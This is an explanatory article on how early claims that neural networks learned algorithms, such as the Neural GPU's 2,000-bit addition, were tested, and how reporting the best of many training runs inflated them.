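# How early claims that neural networks learned algorithms were tested, and how the tests were later tightened

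## What it means for a network to extrapolate an algorithm

A neural network extrapolates when it performs correctly on inputs longer or harder than any it met in training. When the inputs differ in length, researchers also call this length generalization. Between 2014 and 2018, several groups reported that small networks trained only on short problems, such as adding 20-bit numbers, could solve far longer ones, and they described these networks as having learned algorithms. Later researchers asked more broadly whether a network trained only on easy instances of a problem can solve harder ones, an ability usually called easy-to-hard generalization.

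An algorithm is a finite list of steps that gives the right answer for every valid input, whatever its size. Someone who has learned school addition on three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers without further teaching. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, call the ability to handle inputs of any size an essential property of algorithms, which is why researchers in the field give so much weight to tests on long inputs. A table of memorised answers could match an algorithm on short inputs but would have no entries for long ones.

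### Binary addition, lowest bit first

Many of the tests use binary addition, with the lowest bit written first so that carries travel from left to right. In this notation, nine (8 + 1) is 1 0 0 1 and five (4 + 1) is 1 0 1 0.

| | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry coming in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (fourteen) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column holds two ones, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The second column absorbs the carry, and no later column produces another. In 15 + 1, by contrast, written as 1 1 1 1 plus 1 0 0 0, the carry from the first column passes through all the others and becomes a fifth bit, giving 0 0 0 0 1. A carry chain is a stretch of digits through which a single carry passes.

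Binary addition uses the same rule in every column: add the two bits and the incoming carry, write down the low bit of the result, and carry the rest. If the two numbers arrive side by side, one column at a time, a machine needs only one bit of memory to add them. Kaiser and Sutskever gave their networks a harder version, with all of the first number, then a plus sign, then all of the second. The networks had to combine bits that were 21 places apart for 20-bit numbers and 2,001 places apart for 2,000-bit numbers.

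### Training, runs and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In supervised training on input-output pairs, researchers supply problems and their correct answers. A training program runs the network on a batch of problems, measures how far the outputs are from the answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The training data doesn't include the carrying rule. Kaiser and Sutskever used about 10,000 random examples for each length up to 20 bits, or about 200,000 in total. There are about a trillion different pairs of 20-bit numbers.

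The training range is the set of problem lengths or sizes used in training, here 1 to 20 bits. A network that correctly adds a new pair of 20-bit numbers has generalised in the ordinary sense, and statistical theory gives some reason to expect this. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) explains that the theory predicts low error on new inputs if they come from the same distribution as the training data and the training examples outnumber the parameters. A 200-bit number does not come from that distribution, and Price and colleagues wrote that nobody yet had a formal reason to expect this kind of extrapolation to succeed.

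Suppose a network adds correctly except that it drops any carry after 20 columns. If it was trained on 20-bit numbers, its training error is the same as that of a network with the true rule, and more 20-bit examples would not distinguish the two. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suspected that the networks they saw fail had a similar problem and had come to depend on irrelevant features of the training examples, including their length.

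Whether a network extrapolates also depends partly on chance. Each complete training of a network, called a run, starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce networks that behave differently on long inputs. Price and colleagues found that only a fraction of otherwise identical runs produced a network that extrapolated.

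Most of these studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is correct. A 2,000-bit sum with one wrong bit scores zero, which is strict but reasonable, since the sum is wrong. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) apply the same standard to mazes, so the network must mark the whole path and nothing else.

### The Neural Turing Machine and the Neural GPU

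*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network an external memory that it could read and write. In the experiments, the memory was a table of 128 locations, each holding 20 numbers. At every step, a controller network takes in an input, emits an output and controls one or more read and write heads. Each head assigns every location i a share w(i), with the shares summing to 1, whereas an ordinary computer would pick a single location. A read returns the blend Σ w(i)M(i), where M(i) is the content of location i. A write first erases some of each location and then adds new content, both in proportion to the shares. Spreading reads and writes across locations helps training because a small change in the network's weights then makes a small change in its output, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust them. A head can find a location by the similarity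 of its content to a search key, or by shifting from the location it used last. Shifting by one place at a time is enough to store a sequence item by item and read it back in order, which is roughly how a programmer would write a copying routine. Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of 1 to 20 items and wanted to know whether it could also copy sequences of 100. The simplest version for copying had about 17,000 weights, and adding memory locations does not increase that number.

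The Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever keeps its state in a grid of cells, with no separate memory or heads. For an input of n symbols, the grid is 4 cells wide and n long, and each cell holds 24 numbers. The input goes into the first column, one symbol per cell, and all the other cells start at zero. A single rule then updates every cell at once, using only the numbers in that cell and its near neighbors. The network applies this rule n times and then outputs the answer from the first column. Two 20-bit numbers and a plus sign make 41 symbols, so the rule runs 41 times. With 2,000-bit numbers, it runs 4,001 times on a grid 4,001 cells long, using the same 30,000 or so weights. Since the grid and the number of steps both grow with n, the total work grows as n², which allows for tasks like long multiplication, where the work grows faster than the length of the input. Kaiser and Sutskever compare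 the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that all follow one fixed local rule. Such an automaton can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, so it is plausible that good weights exist, though this doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

Graves and colleagues described the general difficulty when they wrote of earlier networks that "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice". A network must accept long inputs to extrapolate, but whether it does extrapolate depends on its weights, which it learned from short inputs alone.

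### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "the network learned the algorithm" can carry at least three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The existence claim is that training can sometimes produce a network that extrapolates. One network is enough to establish it, provided that researchers test that network on inputs that are beyond the training range and were not used to select it. Failed runs, however many, do not count against this claim. Kaiser and Sutskever reported error-free addition and multiplication at 2,000 bits from the best of 729 runs, and this was the claim their result could support. It was a real discovery, since earlier networks had managed nothing comparable on multiplication.

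The reliability claim is that training usually produces such a network. Failed runs matter as much as successful ones for this claim, so researchers have to fix a threshold in advance, train many networks from different seeds, and report the success rate, which is the share of runs that pass the threshold on the long or hard test. A single excellent network is compatible with a success rate of nine in ten or one in a thousand.

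The correctness claim, which Cai and colleagues call perfect generalization, is that a particular trained network gives the right answer on every input. This is what people ordinarily mean when they say that a program implements an algorithm. It is by far the hardest claim to support, because no finite test can cover infinitely many inputs. If a network answers 10,000 random 100-bit additions without error, the usual statistical reasoning gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 problems drawn in the same way. That result is no evidence about 101-bit additions, and it is very weak evidence about rare kinds of 100-bit addition, such as those with long carry chains, on which these networks turned out to fail.

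Computer scientists knew of this difficulty long before it arose again with neural networks. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. This led to Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead.

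Cai and colleagues proved that a trained neural network would correctly add numbers of any length. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which learns from step-by-step records of a program's execution rather than from input-output pairs alone. The original version carries its internal state from one column to the next, so the number of situations it can get into grows with the length of the problem. Cai and colleagues changed the training records so that the addition routine calls itself after each column. Each call starts from a blank internal state, so what happens inside it no longer depends on how many columns came before. That leaves a finite list of situations to check: the base cases, where the routine stops, and the reduction rules, by which it passes a shorter problem to the next call. They ran the trained network on inputs covering the whole list and found that every step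 matched the correct program, which completed the proof.

The addition results of Cai and colleagues show how little a network's outputs reveal about whether it has learned an algorithm. After training on problems of at most three digits, both the ordinary and the self-calling version passed every test up to 5,000 digits, but only the self-calling version came with a proof of correctness. The ordinary version did fail on quicksort. After training on arrays of length 5, it sorted all 30 random test arrays of length 7, so tests that stopped there would have missed the problem. Its accuracy fell to 73% at length 11 and about 3% at length 30.

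The proof requires a correct reference program to compare against and training records that already spell out the steps, which is much more help than the Neural Turing Machine or the Neural GPU had.

### Easy labels and hard problems

Neural networks aren't needed for addition, but part of the interest in whether they can extrapolate comes from AI supervision, where people may be able to label only the easier problems reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that labels in specialised fields are expensive and often wrong. Even people who have a doctorate or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of the answers wrong on some sets of objective questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ask whether a model can do well on harder tasks when humans supervise only the easier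 ones. They trained models to grade solutions to the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, and found that these graders also helped to select better solutions at the harder levels.

Sun and colleagues could check this because the hard problems had known answers. People worry most about situations where the answers are not known. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do safety research whose quality humans cannot dependably judge. A developer could train such systems on related tasks that are easier to supervise and trust the skill to carry over, but nobody can directly measure whether it has if nobody can evaluate the hard task. The difference between existence and reliability then matters in practice, because a developer who cannot score the hard answers cannot train 729 networks and keep the one that works.

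Arithmetic and mazes are useful for studying extrapolation because an ordinary program can supply the right answer at any size, so researchers can check a network's answers where a real supervisor could not. They also know the training range exactly, since the network starts from random weights and trains on one task. The same features limit what researchers can conclude from the results. The early networks were tiny, with between about 15,000 and 500,000 weights for the Neural Turing Machine, and these studies do not measure what current large models can do.

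Separate studies of large language models have produced mixed findings. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. Gains on harder levels were limited and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some scores fell below those of the model before the extra training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a more favourable result on tasks such as planning. Training only on easy instances improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Kordi and colleagues also used that method, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

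## What the papers of 2014 to 2018 tested and reported

Seven papers published between 2014 and 2018 contain the main claims that neural networks had learned algorithms, and each introduced a new network design. The first design was the Neural Turing Machine of Graves and colleagues, and the strongest result came from the Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever.

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, attached stacks to a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. A stack is a memory in which only the top item can be accessed. Pushing adds an item on top, and popping removes the top item and exposes the one beneath. The network gives each action a probability, and the new top item is p(push) times the new value plus p(pop) times the item beneath the old top. Grefenstette, Hermann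 and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, built a different stack that also allows partial pushes and pops. They also built a queue, which releases the oldest item first, and a double-ended queue, which can add and remove items at both ends. In their version, every item keeps its value and has a strength between 0 and 1, which popping reduces.

*Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) describes a network with 14 ready-made operations, such as adding, comparing, and reading or writing a memory cell. At each step the network wires these operations into a small circuit. A cell can hold the address of another cell, called a pointer, so the network can follow links through a list or a tree. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) extended the Neural Turing Machine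 into the Differentiable Neural Computer, which also tracks which memory locations are free and the order in which it wrote to them. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) adapted the Transformer, the design behind most later language models. The Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly instead of a fixed series of different layers, so the number of steps can grow with the input.

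These groups wanted to show that a new design could do something existing ones could not, and long inputs made the difference visible. Graves and colleagues called their 2014 experiments preliminary, and tested long sequences because they considered extrapolation the main sign of a compact internal program. Joulin and Mikolov were interested in which simple patterns defeat standard networks. Grefenstette and colleagues had machine translation in mind, and for Dehghani and colleagues the algorithmic tasks were a small part of a paper mostly about language. None of the groups set out to measure how dependably training works, and one good network was enough for most of their purposes. The tests are therefore better suited to showing that such a network exists than that training reliably produces one.

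### The test protocols

The table gives the main long or transfer tests from each paper. "Not stated" means that the text of the paper contains no answer.

| Network | Task | Training range | Longest test | Number of test inputs | How drawn | Runs | Run reported | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine (2014) | Copying | 1 to 20 items | 120 items | One example at each of five lengths | Random bits | Not stated | Not stated | Plots of outputs beside correct answers |
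| Stack network (2015) | Counting patterns | n below 20 | n = 60 | Every n up to 60 | Generated from the pattern | Not stated | Not stated | Share of values of n predicted correctly |
| Stack network (2015) | Binary addition | Two numbers with fewer than 20 bits in total | 60 bits in total | Not stated | Top bit always 1; otherwise not stated | "Multiple" | Average | Exact match |
| Stack, queue and double-ended queue networks (2015) | Copying, reversing, swapping pairs, two artificial grammars | 8 to 64 symbols | 128 symbols | 1,000 | Random symbols and lengths; random sentences | Not stated | Best by score on training data | Exact match; share correct before the first error |
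| Neural GPU (2015) | Binary addition and multiplication | 1 to 20 bits | 2,000 bits | Not stated | Not stated | 729 per result | Best | Exact match |
| Neural Random-Access Machine (2015) | Five array tasks | Up to 15 or 20 elements | 50 elements | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One with zero training error | Share of memory cells wrong |
| Differentiable Neural Computer (2016) | Routes on a map of the London Underground | Random graphs of increasing complexity | 84 connections, 7-step routes | Every 4-step shortest path; number of 7-step routes not stated | Exhaustive; random walks | 20 | Average | Whole route correct |
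| Universal Transformer (2018) | Copying, reversing and adding decimal strings | 40 symbols | 400 symbols | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Exact match; share of symbols correct |

The papers most often omit the number of test inputs. Only Grefenstette and colleagues gave a plain count, 1,000 sequences for each round of testing. The Neural GPU's perfect score at 2,000 bits could come from ten sums or ten thousand, so readers can't work out what failure rate it rules out.

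Kaiser and Sutskever allowed leading zeros so that they could pad numbers of different lengths to the same size. A 2,000-bit problem could therefore contain much shorter numbers. They do not describe their sampling procedure, so it is unclear how often this happened. Joulin and Mikolov avoided the problem by setting the top bit of every number to 1.

Their counting patterns are a special case because they can be tested exhaustively up to a given length. In the simplest pattern, the network reads a stream in which n copies of the letter a precede n copies of b, and it must predict every b after the first and then the a that starts the next sequence. There is only one such sequence for each n, so a test on every n up to 60 leaves none out. A network that succeeds only within the training range gets about a third of the 60 values right, so anything above 33.3% must come from longer sequences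 than those in training.

Kurach and colleagues chose the sizes of their harder problems in a way that makes the results look better. Their graph plots error against maximum problem size, and the point at 20 is an average over sizes drawn evenly from 1 to 20. For tasks trained on sizes 1 to 10, half of the problems at that point are no larger than those used in training. If the network made no mistakes on that half, its error rate on the larger problems would be twice the plotted figure.

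The groups also chose which network to report in different ways. Grefenstette and colleagues chose theirs by training perplexity, a measure of how well a network predicts the training sequences, and noted that this usually missed the run that performed best. Kurach and colleagues took a network with zero training error for each easy task. Neither rule uses results from the long test, so neither favors networks that did well on it by chance. Joulin and Mikolov averaged their addition scores over several runs, which was unusual, but their runs restarted from new random weights when training failed, which makes the average higher than one over single attempts.

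In an appendix, Grefenstette and colleagues explain that their early work on the soft stack also required restarts: they had to retrain with new seeds until the network behaved algorithmically. They traced the problem to networks that initially tended to pop more than they pushed. Such a network discards each item one step after storing it, so it gets almost no training signal about what to keep. Starting with a small bias against popping fixed the problem for every seed they tried on short copying sequences, and they used that setting in all the published experiments.

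Graves and colleagues departed most clearly from common practice in testing the Differentiable Neural Computer. They based their results on 20 networks with the same settings but different random starting weights, although they had chosen those settings through large searches. For one set of reading-comprehension puzzles, they reported both the best network's score and the average over all 20.

*Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015), by Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, is another exception. They trained the Neural Random-Access Machine from the same 100 seeds with and without random noise in the weight updates, and more than ten times as many runs reached a correct answer with noise.

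Three of the seven papers, on the stack network, the Neural GPU and the Universal Transformer, link to released code. Graves and colleagues promised in 2016 to release theirs within six months. Readers can learn from code how test problems were generated, but not necessarily which settings produced a published table. Kaiser and Sutskever left the training details they thought less relevant out of their paper and in their code, so the paper alone doesn't give the full protocol.

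Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on nested arithmetic, logic and list problems. It also specifies that the test problems were uniformly distributed, with 100 at each depth of nesting. However, its graph of training progress averages only the seeds that converged.

### The Neural GPU's results

Kaiser and Sutskever compared three networks trained on numbers of up to 20 bits. These included the stack network of Joulin and Mikolov and an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, with an attention mechanism that let it look back at any part of the input. The scores are the percentages of outputs that matched the correct answer exactly.

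| Task and length | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 25 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
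| Multiplication, 200 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | Not tested | 0% |

The addition rows show why a single test length can mislead. All three networks are perfect at 20 bits, and two are still perfect at 25. The multiplication results are different because the LSTM could not learn even the training problems.

The comparison was fairer than many, because Kaiser and Sutskever gave the LSTM the same training techniques as their own network. They also trained the stack network 729 times from different seeds, using Joulin and Mikolov's program, and reported its best result too. But the stack network did not get the extra training techniques, so part of the gap could come from the training rather than the design. Joulin and Mikolov's paper had tested pairs of numbers with at most 60 bits in total, so the zeros at 200 bits do not contradict its claims.

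The Neural GPU also copied, reversed, duplicated and sorted strings of bits, with no errors found in testing. For copying and reversing, it was trained on sequences of up to 41 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 4,001. Some networks trained on only 100 addition examples of each length, about 2,000 in all, still added 200-bit numbers well, but none learned multiplication from so few examples.

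In the abstract, Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that they observed "no errors whatsoever" in testing, even on much longer numbers. In the introduction, they limited the claim to the inputs they tested, which went up to 2,000 bits, and in the results they added that technical limits kept them from going much further. They did not explain until the section on training techniques that each result came from a search over 729 networks, of which usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. In discussing what did not work well, they asked how more of the networks could be made to generalise.

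The paper disclosed this weakness twice and treated it as an open research problem. Its abstract is also literally true of the networks in the table. But most of the training runs produced a network that could not add 2,000-bit numbers, and a reader who stopped at the abstract would probably assume that training a Neural GPU normally produces one that can.

Performance also fell when the inputs were decimal. A larger version of the network learned the other tasks in decimal, but no version learned long decimal multiplication. Averaging the outputs of five networks partly remedied the unreliable training on binary tasks, and the combination almost always generalised perfectly.

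### Results on the other networks

Graves and colleagues plotted the Neural Turing Machine's copies of sequences of length 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. The first four contain very few mistakes. In the longest, the network wrote one item twice, which pushed everything after it back by one place. Graves and colleagues noted the error and called the result subjectively close to a correct copy, which is fair, though it would score zero on exact match. They could not have tested lengths much beyond 120, because the memory had 128 locations and the network would have overwritten the start of a longer sequence.

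In another of their tasks, the network had to repeat a sequence a given number of times and then emit an end marker. Training used up to ten items and ten repetitions. The network handled longer sequences almost perfectly. With more repetitions, it kept copying fairly accurately but failed to track how many it had made, and put an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They suspected the input format, which gave the number of repetitions as a single scaled quantity. In a recall task, the network was given a list of items and then one item from it, and had to produce the next. After training on lists of up to 6 items, the better version was nearly perfect on lists of 12.

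The gap between the abstract and the experiments is widest for sorting. In the abstract, Graves and colleagues list sorting among the algorithms their network could infer. In the experiment, every input had 20 items and the network had to output the top 16 in order. They report no test on longer lists. Their evidence that the network had learned an algorithm was how it used its memory. It appeared to use each item's priority to choose where to store it, and then to read the locations in order. This is a plausible sorting method, but they observed it only within the training range.

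Joulin and Mikolov claimed only that a recurrent network with a trainable memory can learn "some basic algorithms", and their results support that. When its probabilities were rounded to definite choices at test time, their stack network was correct for every tested n on all five counting patterns. Without rounding, it scored 43.3% on the hardest pattern, in which the number of c's equals the number of a's and b's together. A plain LSTM scored 100% on three of the five patterns, and Joulin and Mikolov thought it would reach 100% on the others with better settings. The stack network also extrapolated on addition, but some runs did not, which widened the error bars.

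Grefenstette and colleagues also qualified their claim, writing in the abstract that their networks are "often" able to learn the underlying algorithm. The double-ended queue network copied and reversed all 1,000 test sequences correctly, at up to twice the training length. The best LSTM copied 98% of sequences within the training range and 1% of longer ones. The simpler memories succeeded only on the task that fitted their structure, which was copying for the queue and reversing for the stack.

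On one of the two artificial grammars, which imitates moving a verb to the end of a sentence, the ordinary LSTM scored 98% on inputs within the training range and on longer ones. The authors thought it could rely on short-range patterns in the grammar. A high score on long inputs is weak evidence for a new kind of memory if a network without it scores nearly as well.

Kurach and colleagues divided their ten tasks into easy and hard. On the five easy tasks, such as reversing an array, the networks made no errors up to size 50, where the computer's memory ran out. The hard tasks involved linked lists, trees, merging and permutations. Training often reached a low error for only about 1 in 100 combinations of settings, and even with the best settings only about 11% of random seeds reached zero error. On larger problems, the results ranged from almost perfect for permutations to weak for merging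 two sorted lists and searching a linked list.

Their abstract makes the strongest kind of claim in these papers, that the solutions to easier tasks work for sequences of any length. For two of these tasks, copying an array and adding 1 to each element, they rounded the network's choices so that it built definite circuits, examined the circuits by hand, and confirmed that the circuits work at any length if the network has enough steps. They tested the other three easy tasks only up to length 50, so the claim goes somewhat further than the evidence.

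Graves and colleagues tested the Differentiable Neural Computer differently. They trained it on random graphs, then gave it the connections between central London Underground stations, in random order, and asked it about routes. It followed seven-step directions correctly 98.8% of the time, but found a shortest path for only 55.3% of the four-step journeys, even though it could choose only connections that existed. On an invented family tree, it correctly answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relationships such as "maternal great uncle".

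These experiments tested whether skill acquired on random graphs carries over to realistic ones, which is not quite a test of extrapolation. The shortest-path task included routes of up to five steps, and the relationships in training ran from two to five, so the four-step questions were no longer than the training ones. Graves and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the network can learn such tasks and then generalise them to transport networks and family trees, but gave no success rates. Wayne and Graves (2016) likewise opened *Differentiable neural computers*, a post for the website of their employer, DeepMind, with the network's ability to answer questions about "even a map of the London Underground". A reader would be unlikely to guess from these descriptions that the network missed almost half of the shortest paths.

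Dehghani and colleagues began from the failure of ordinary Transformers to copy strings longer than those in training, and presented the Universal Transformer as a design that addresses such failures. After training at length 40, these were the exact-match scores at length 400:

| Network | Copying | Reversing | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Transformer | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 35% | 46% | 2% |

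The new design was clearly better, as the abstract claims. It is more doubtful that it had addressed the problem, since it still got 98% of the long additions wrong. The share of individual symbols correct looks much better, at 91% for copying and 96% for reversing. The paper also reports perfect scores for copying and reversing, but these come from a separate set of tasks with a maximum length of 55, and it describes no test of those tasks on longer inputs.

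### How later papers quoted the results

Other researchers' summaries of this work tended to omit details. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) describes a Neural Turing Machine trained on copying at length 20 and tested at length 100. The original paper mentions 100 only as an example of a length its authors were curious about, and shows results for lengths 50 and 120. The survey also says that the network continues to copy as length increases, but omits that it duplicated an item at length 120. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) says that the Neural Turing Machine generalises better than the LSTM on each task and includes sorting as an example, although the sorting experiment did not test inputs longer than those used in training.

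Aleš (2016) returned to the experiment in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, working to improve the original design's accuracy. The paper reported highly accurate copies at six times the training length, the same ratio as 120 to 20.

Papers that introduced new networks could also describe older ones imprecisely. Kaiser and Sutskever cited Grefenstette and colleagues for showing that stack and queue networks can learn bigram flipping, swapping the two symbols in each successive pair. The best exact-match score on that task was 55%. The networks had nearly learned it, since they usually made errors only on the last two symbols, but Grefenstette and colleagues counted the result as a failure to solve the task consistently.

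The Neural GPU's result went through a similar change. Dehghani and colleagues listed the Neural GPU in their table of Universal Transformer scores at length 400, giving it 100% on copying, reversing and addition and citing the 2015 work. They noted that it had needed a special curriculum, in which training moved on to longer problems only after the network had mastered shorter ones, but they did not mention that the published scores came from the best of 729 runs. Their tasks also used decimal digits, whereas the main 2015 results were for binary numbers, and the Neural GPU had done worse with decimal inputs. Kaiser was an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the original experiments is very unlikely to explain the omission.

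## Reporting the best of many training runs, and counting successes instead

The Neural GPU's perfect scores at 2,000 bits came from a search over many training runs. Kaiser and Sutskever picked six quantities that control training and tried three values of each, which makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Two of the six, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the size of the random starting weights, matter for most neural networks. A third was the dropout rate, the share of the network's internal values randomly set to zero during training. The other three were the amount of random noise in the updates, the score a network had to reach before it moved on to longer numbers, and the speed at which several separate copies of the weights merged into one.

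They trained one network for each of the 729 combinations of settings, each from its own random seed, so a single failure could come from either the settings or the seed. Many of the networks worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked at 2,000.

Almost all of the 729 models fitted the training problems, so only a test on longer numbers could have singled out the few that worked on 2,000-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever do not say whether they used different long numbers to choose the best model and to calculate its published score.

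The rival stack network also got 729 runs, though only the random seed varied between them. Matching the number of runs mattered because the best of 729 runs will usually beat the best of ten, even when both come from the same design.

### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

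1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5%, it grows as follows:

| Number of runs | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 729 | 3.6 | 97% |

A group that trained 729 networks would almost certainly have a success to publish. If it trained only ten networks of the same design, it would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing any success, and might reasonably conclude that the design doesn't work.

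The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success, p, which isn't true of a search over different settings. If the chances differ, the probability that all the runs fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities. That product is never larger than (1 − p)^N with p set to the average chance, so the formula gives a minimum for the probability that at least one run succeeds.

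A success rate of about 0.5% is realistic for the Neural GPU on multiplication. In *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, a team that included Kaiser and Sutskever trained Neural GPUs on 20-bit multiplication, tested them on 200-bit numbers, and reported results for 7,290 runs. Without noise in the weight updates, 28 runs had an error below 1%, and with noise, 58 did. The success rates were about 0.4% and 0.8% if there were 7,290 runs of each kind, or about twice as high if 7,290 is the total for both.

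Publishing only the best run would have hidden this improvement. At the lower pair of rates, noise doubled the number of good networks, but a search over 729 runs would find at least one 94% of the time without noise and 99.7% of the time with it.

The same team compared Neural Random-Access Machines with and without noise. Across the three settings they tried, 1%, 0% and 3% of the networks reached perfect accuracy without noise, and 5%, 22% and 7% did with it. The best network was perfect in five of the six groups, so reporting only the best would have hidden the difference in two of the three settings.

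The number of successful runs depends on the pass mark. When the team raised the error limit on 200-bit multiplication from 1% to 5%, the number of successful runs without noise rose from 28 to 387.

### Choosing the winner by its score on the long test

Reporting the best run introduces another bias if researchers choose that run by its score on the long test and then publish the same score. A score on a finite test depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores tends to include a lot of good luck.

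Suppose all 729 networks get 5% of long additions wrong, and each is tested on 100 random problems. A given network has a 0.95^100 chance of a perfect score, or about 0.6%. By the formula above, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 729 gets every problem right. That network is no better than the rest, and it would get about 5% wrong on a fresh set of problems.

With 1,000 test problems the effect practically disappears, since a network with a 5% error rate has almost no chance of answering them all correctly. The number of test problems in the Neural GPU experiments is unknown, so the size of this bias is unknown too. It is very unlikely to explain the whole result, because luck can make a network that is right 95% of the time look perfect, but not one that is nearly always wrong, as the rival networks were at 2,000 bits.

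The simplest remedy is to choose the network on one set of long problems and score it on another. This removes the luck from the score, but the choice still requires the answers to some long problems. Choosing by performance within the training range also removes that requirement, but it would not have helped Kaiser and Sutskever much, because nearly all of their networks did well there.

### What the best run can show

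For an existence claim, the best run is the right one to report, since failed runs do not count against it.

Searching over 729 training runs could not by itself have produced the Neural GPU's ability to multiply long numbers. The chance of at least one success in N runs is at most N times the chance in a single run. A network with random weights has almost no chance of multiplying 2,000-bit numbers correctly, and the chance would still be negligible across 729 such networks. The ability must have come mostly from training, even if training produced it only occasionally.

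Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues gave this defence explicitly in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and reported the highest score, because it "better indicates if an architecture is capable of learning the right algorithm at all". The averages and variances are in an appendix.

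The highest score suits the question Delétang and colleagues were asking, which was whether trained networks fit the Chomsky hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them, such as a fixed number of internal states, a stack, or a tape it can read and write at any point. If one network with a tape learns to duplicate a string, a tape is enough for that task. Their best tape network scored 100% on duplication, while the best networks of the four other designs scored between 50% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

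They took the highest score over other settings as well as over the ten seeds. For the Transformer, these settings included five ways of encoding the position of each symbol, so each of its scores is the best of at least 50 runs. Their pass mark was also fairly lenient. A network needed to get only 90% of the output symbols right on average, so some networks that passed may have got many whole answers wrong.

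Taking the highest score makes failures more convincing, since even the best run did badly, but how much more depends on the number of runs. A design that succeeds in 0.5% of runs would produce no success in 95% of ten-seed experiments. If researchers had tested the Neural GPU on long multiplication with only ten seeds, they would probably have listed it as unable to learn the task. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when a design fails, some set of weights might still solve the task, and that they can report only that their training did not find one.

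### Trying to make success more common

Kaiser and Sutskever reported that averaging the outputs of five networks removed most of the unreliability on binary tasks, but they did not say how they chose the five or how many groups they tried.

If 0.5% of networks work fully, five networks picked at random will include a working one only about 2.5% of the time, so either the groups of five consisted of networks that were already good, or averaging removed most of the errors. Averaging can do that when the networks fail on different inputs, because the correct networks outweigh the wrong one. It can't remove an error that all five share, such as the failures on long carry chains that Price and colleagues found in all the multiplication networks they compared.

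Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, changed the network instead. They replaced the smooth S-shaped functions that the original Neural GPU mostly uses on its internal values, which flatten out near an upper and a lower limit, with straight-line versions that reach their limits exactly. Training can't easily adjust a value that is stuck beyond a limit, so they added a penalty for values that went past the limits. They also let cells copy values directly from their left or right neighbors, and trained on all lengths at once.

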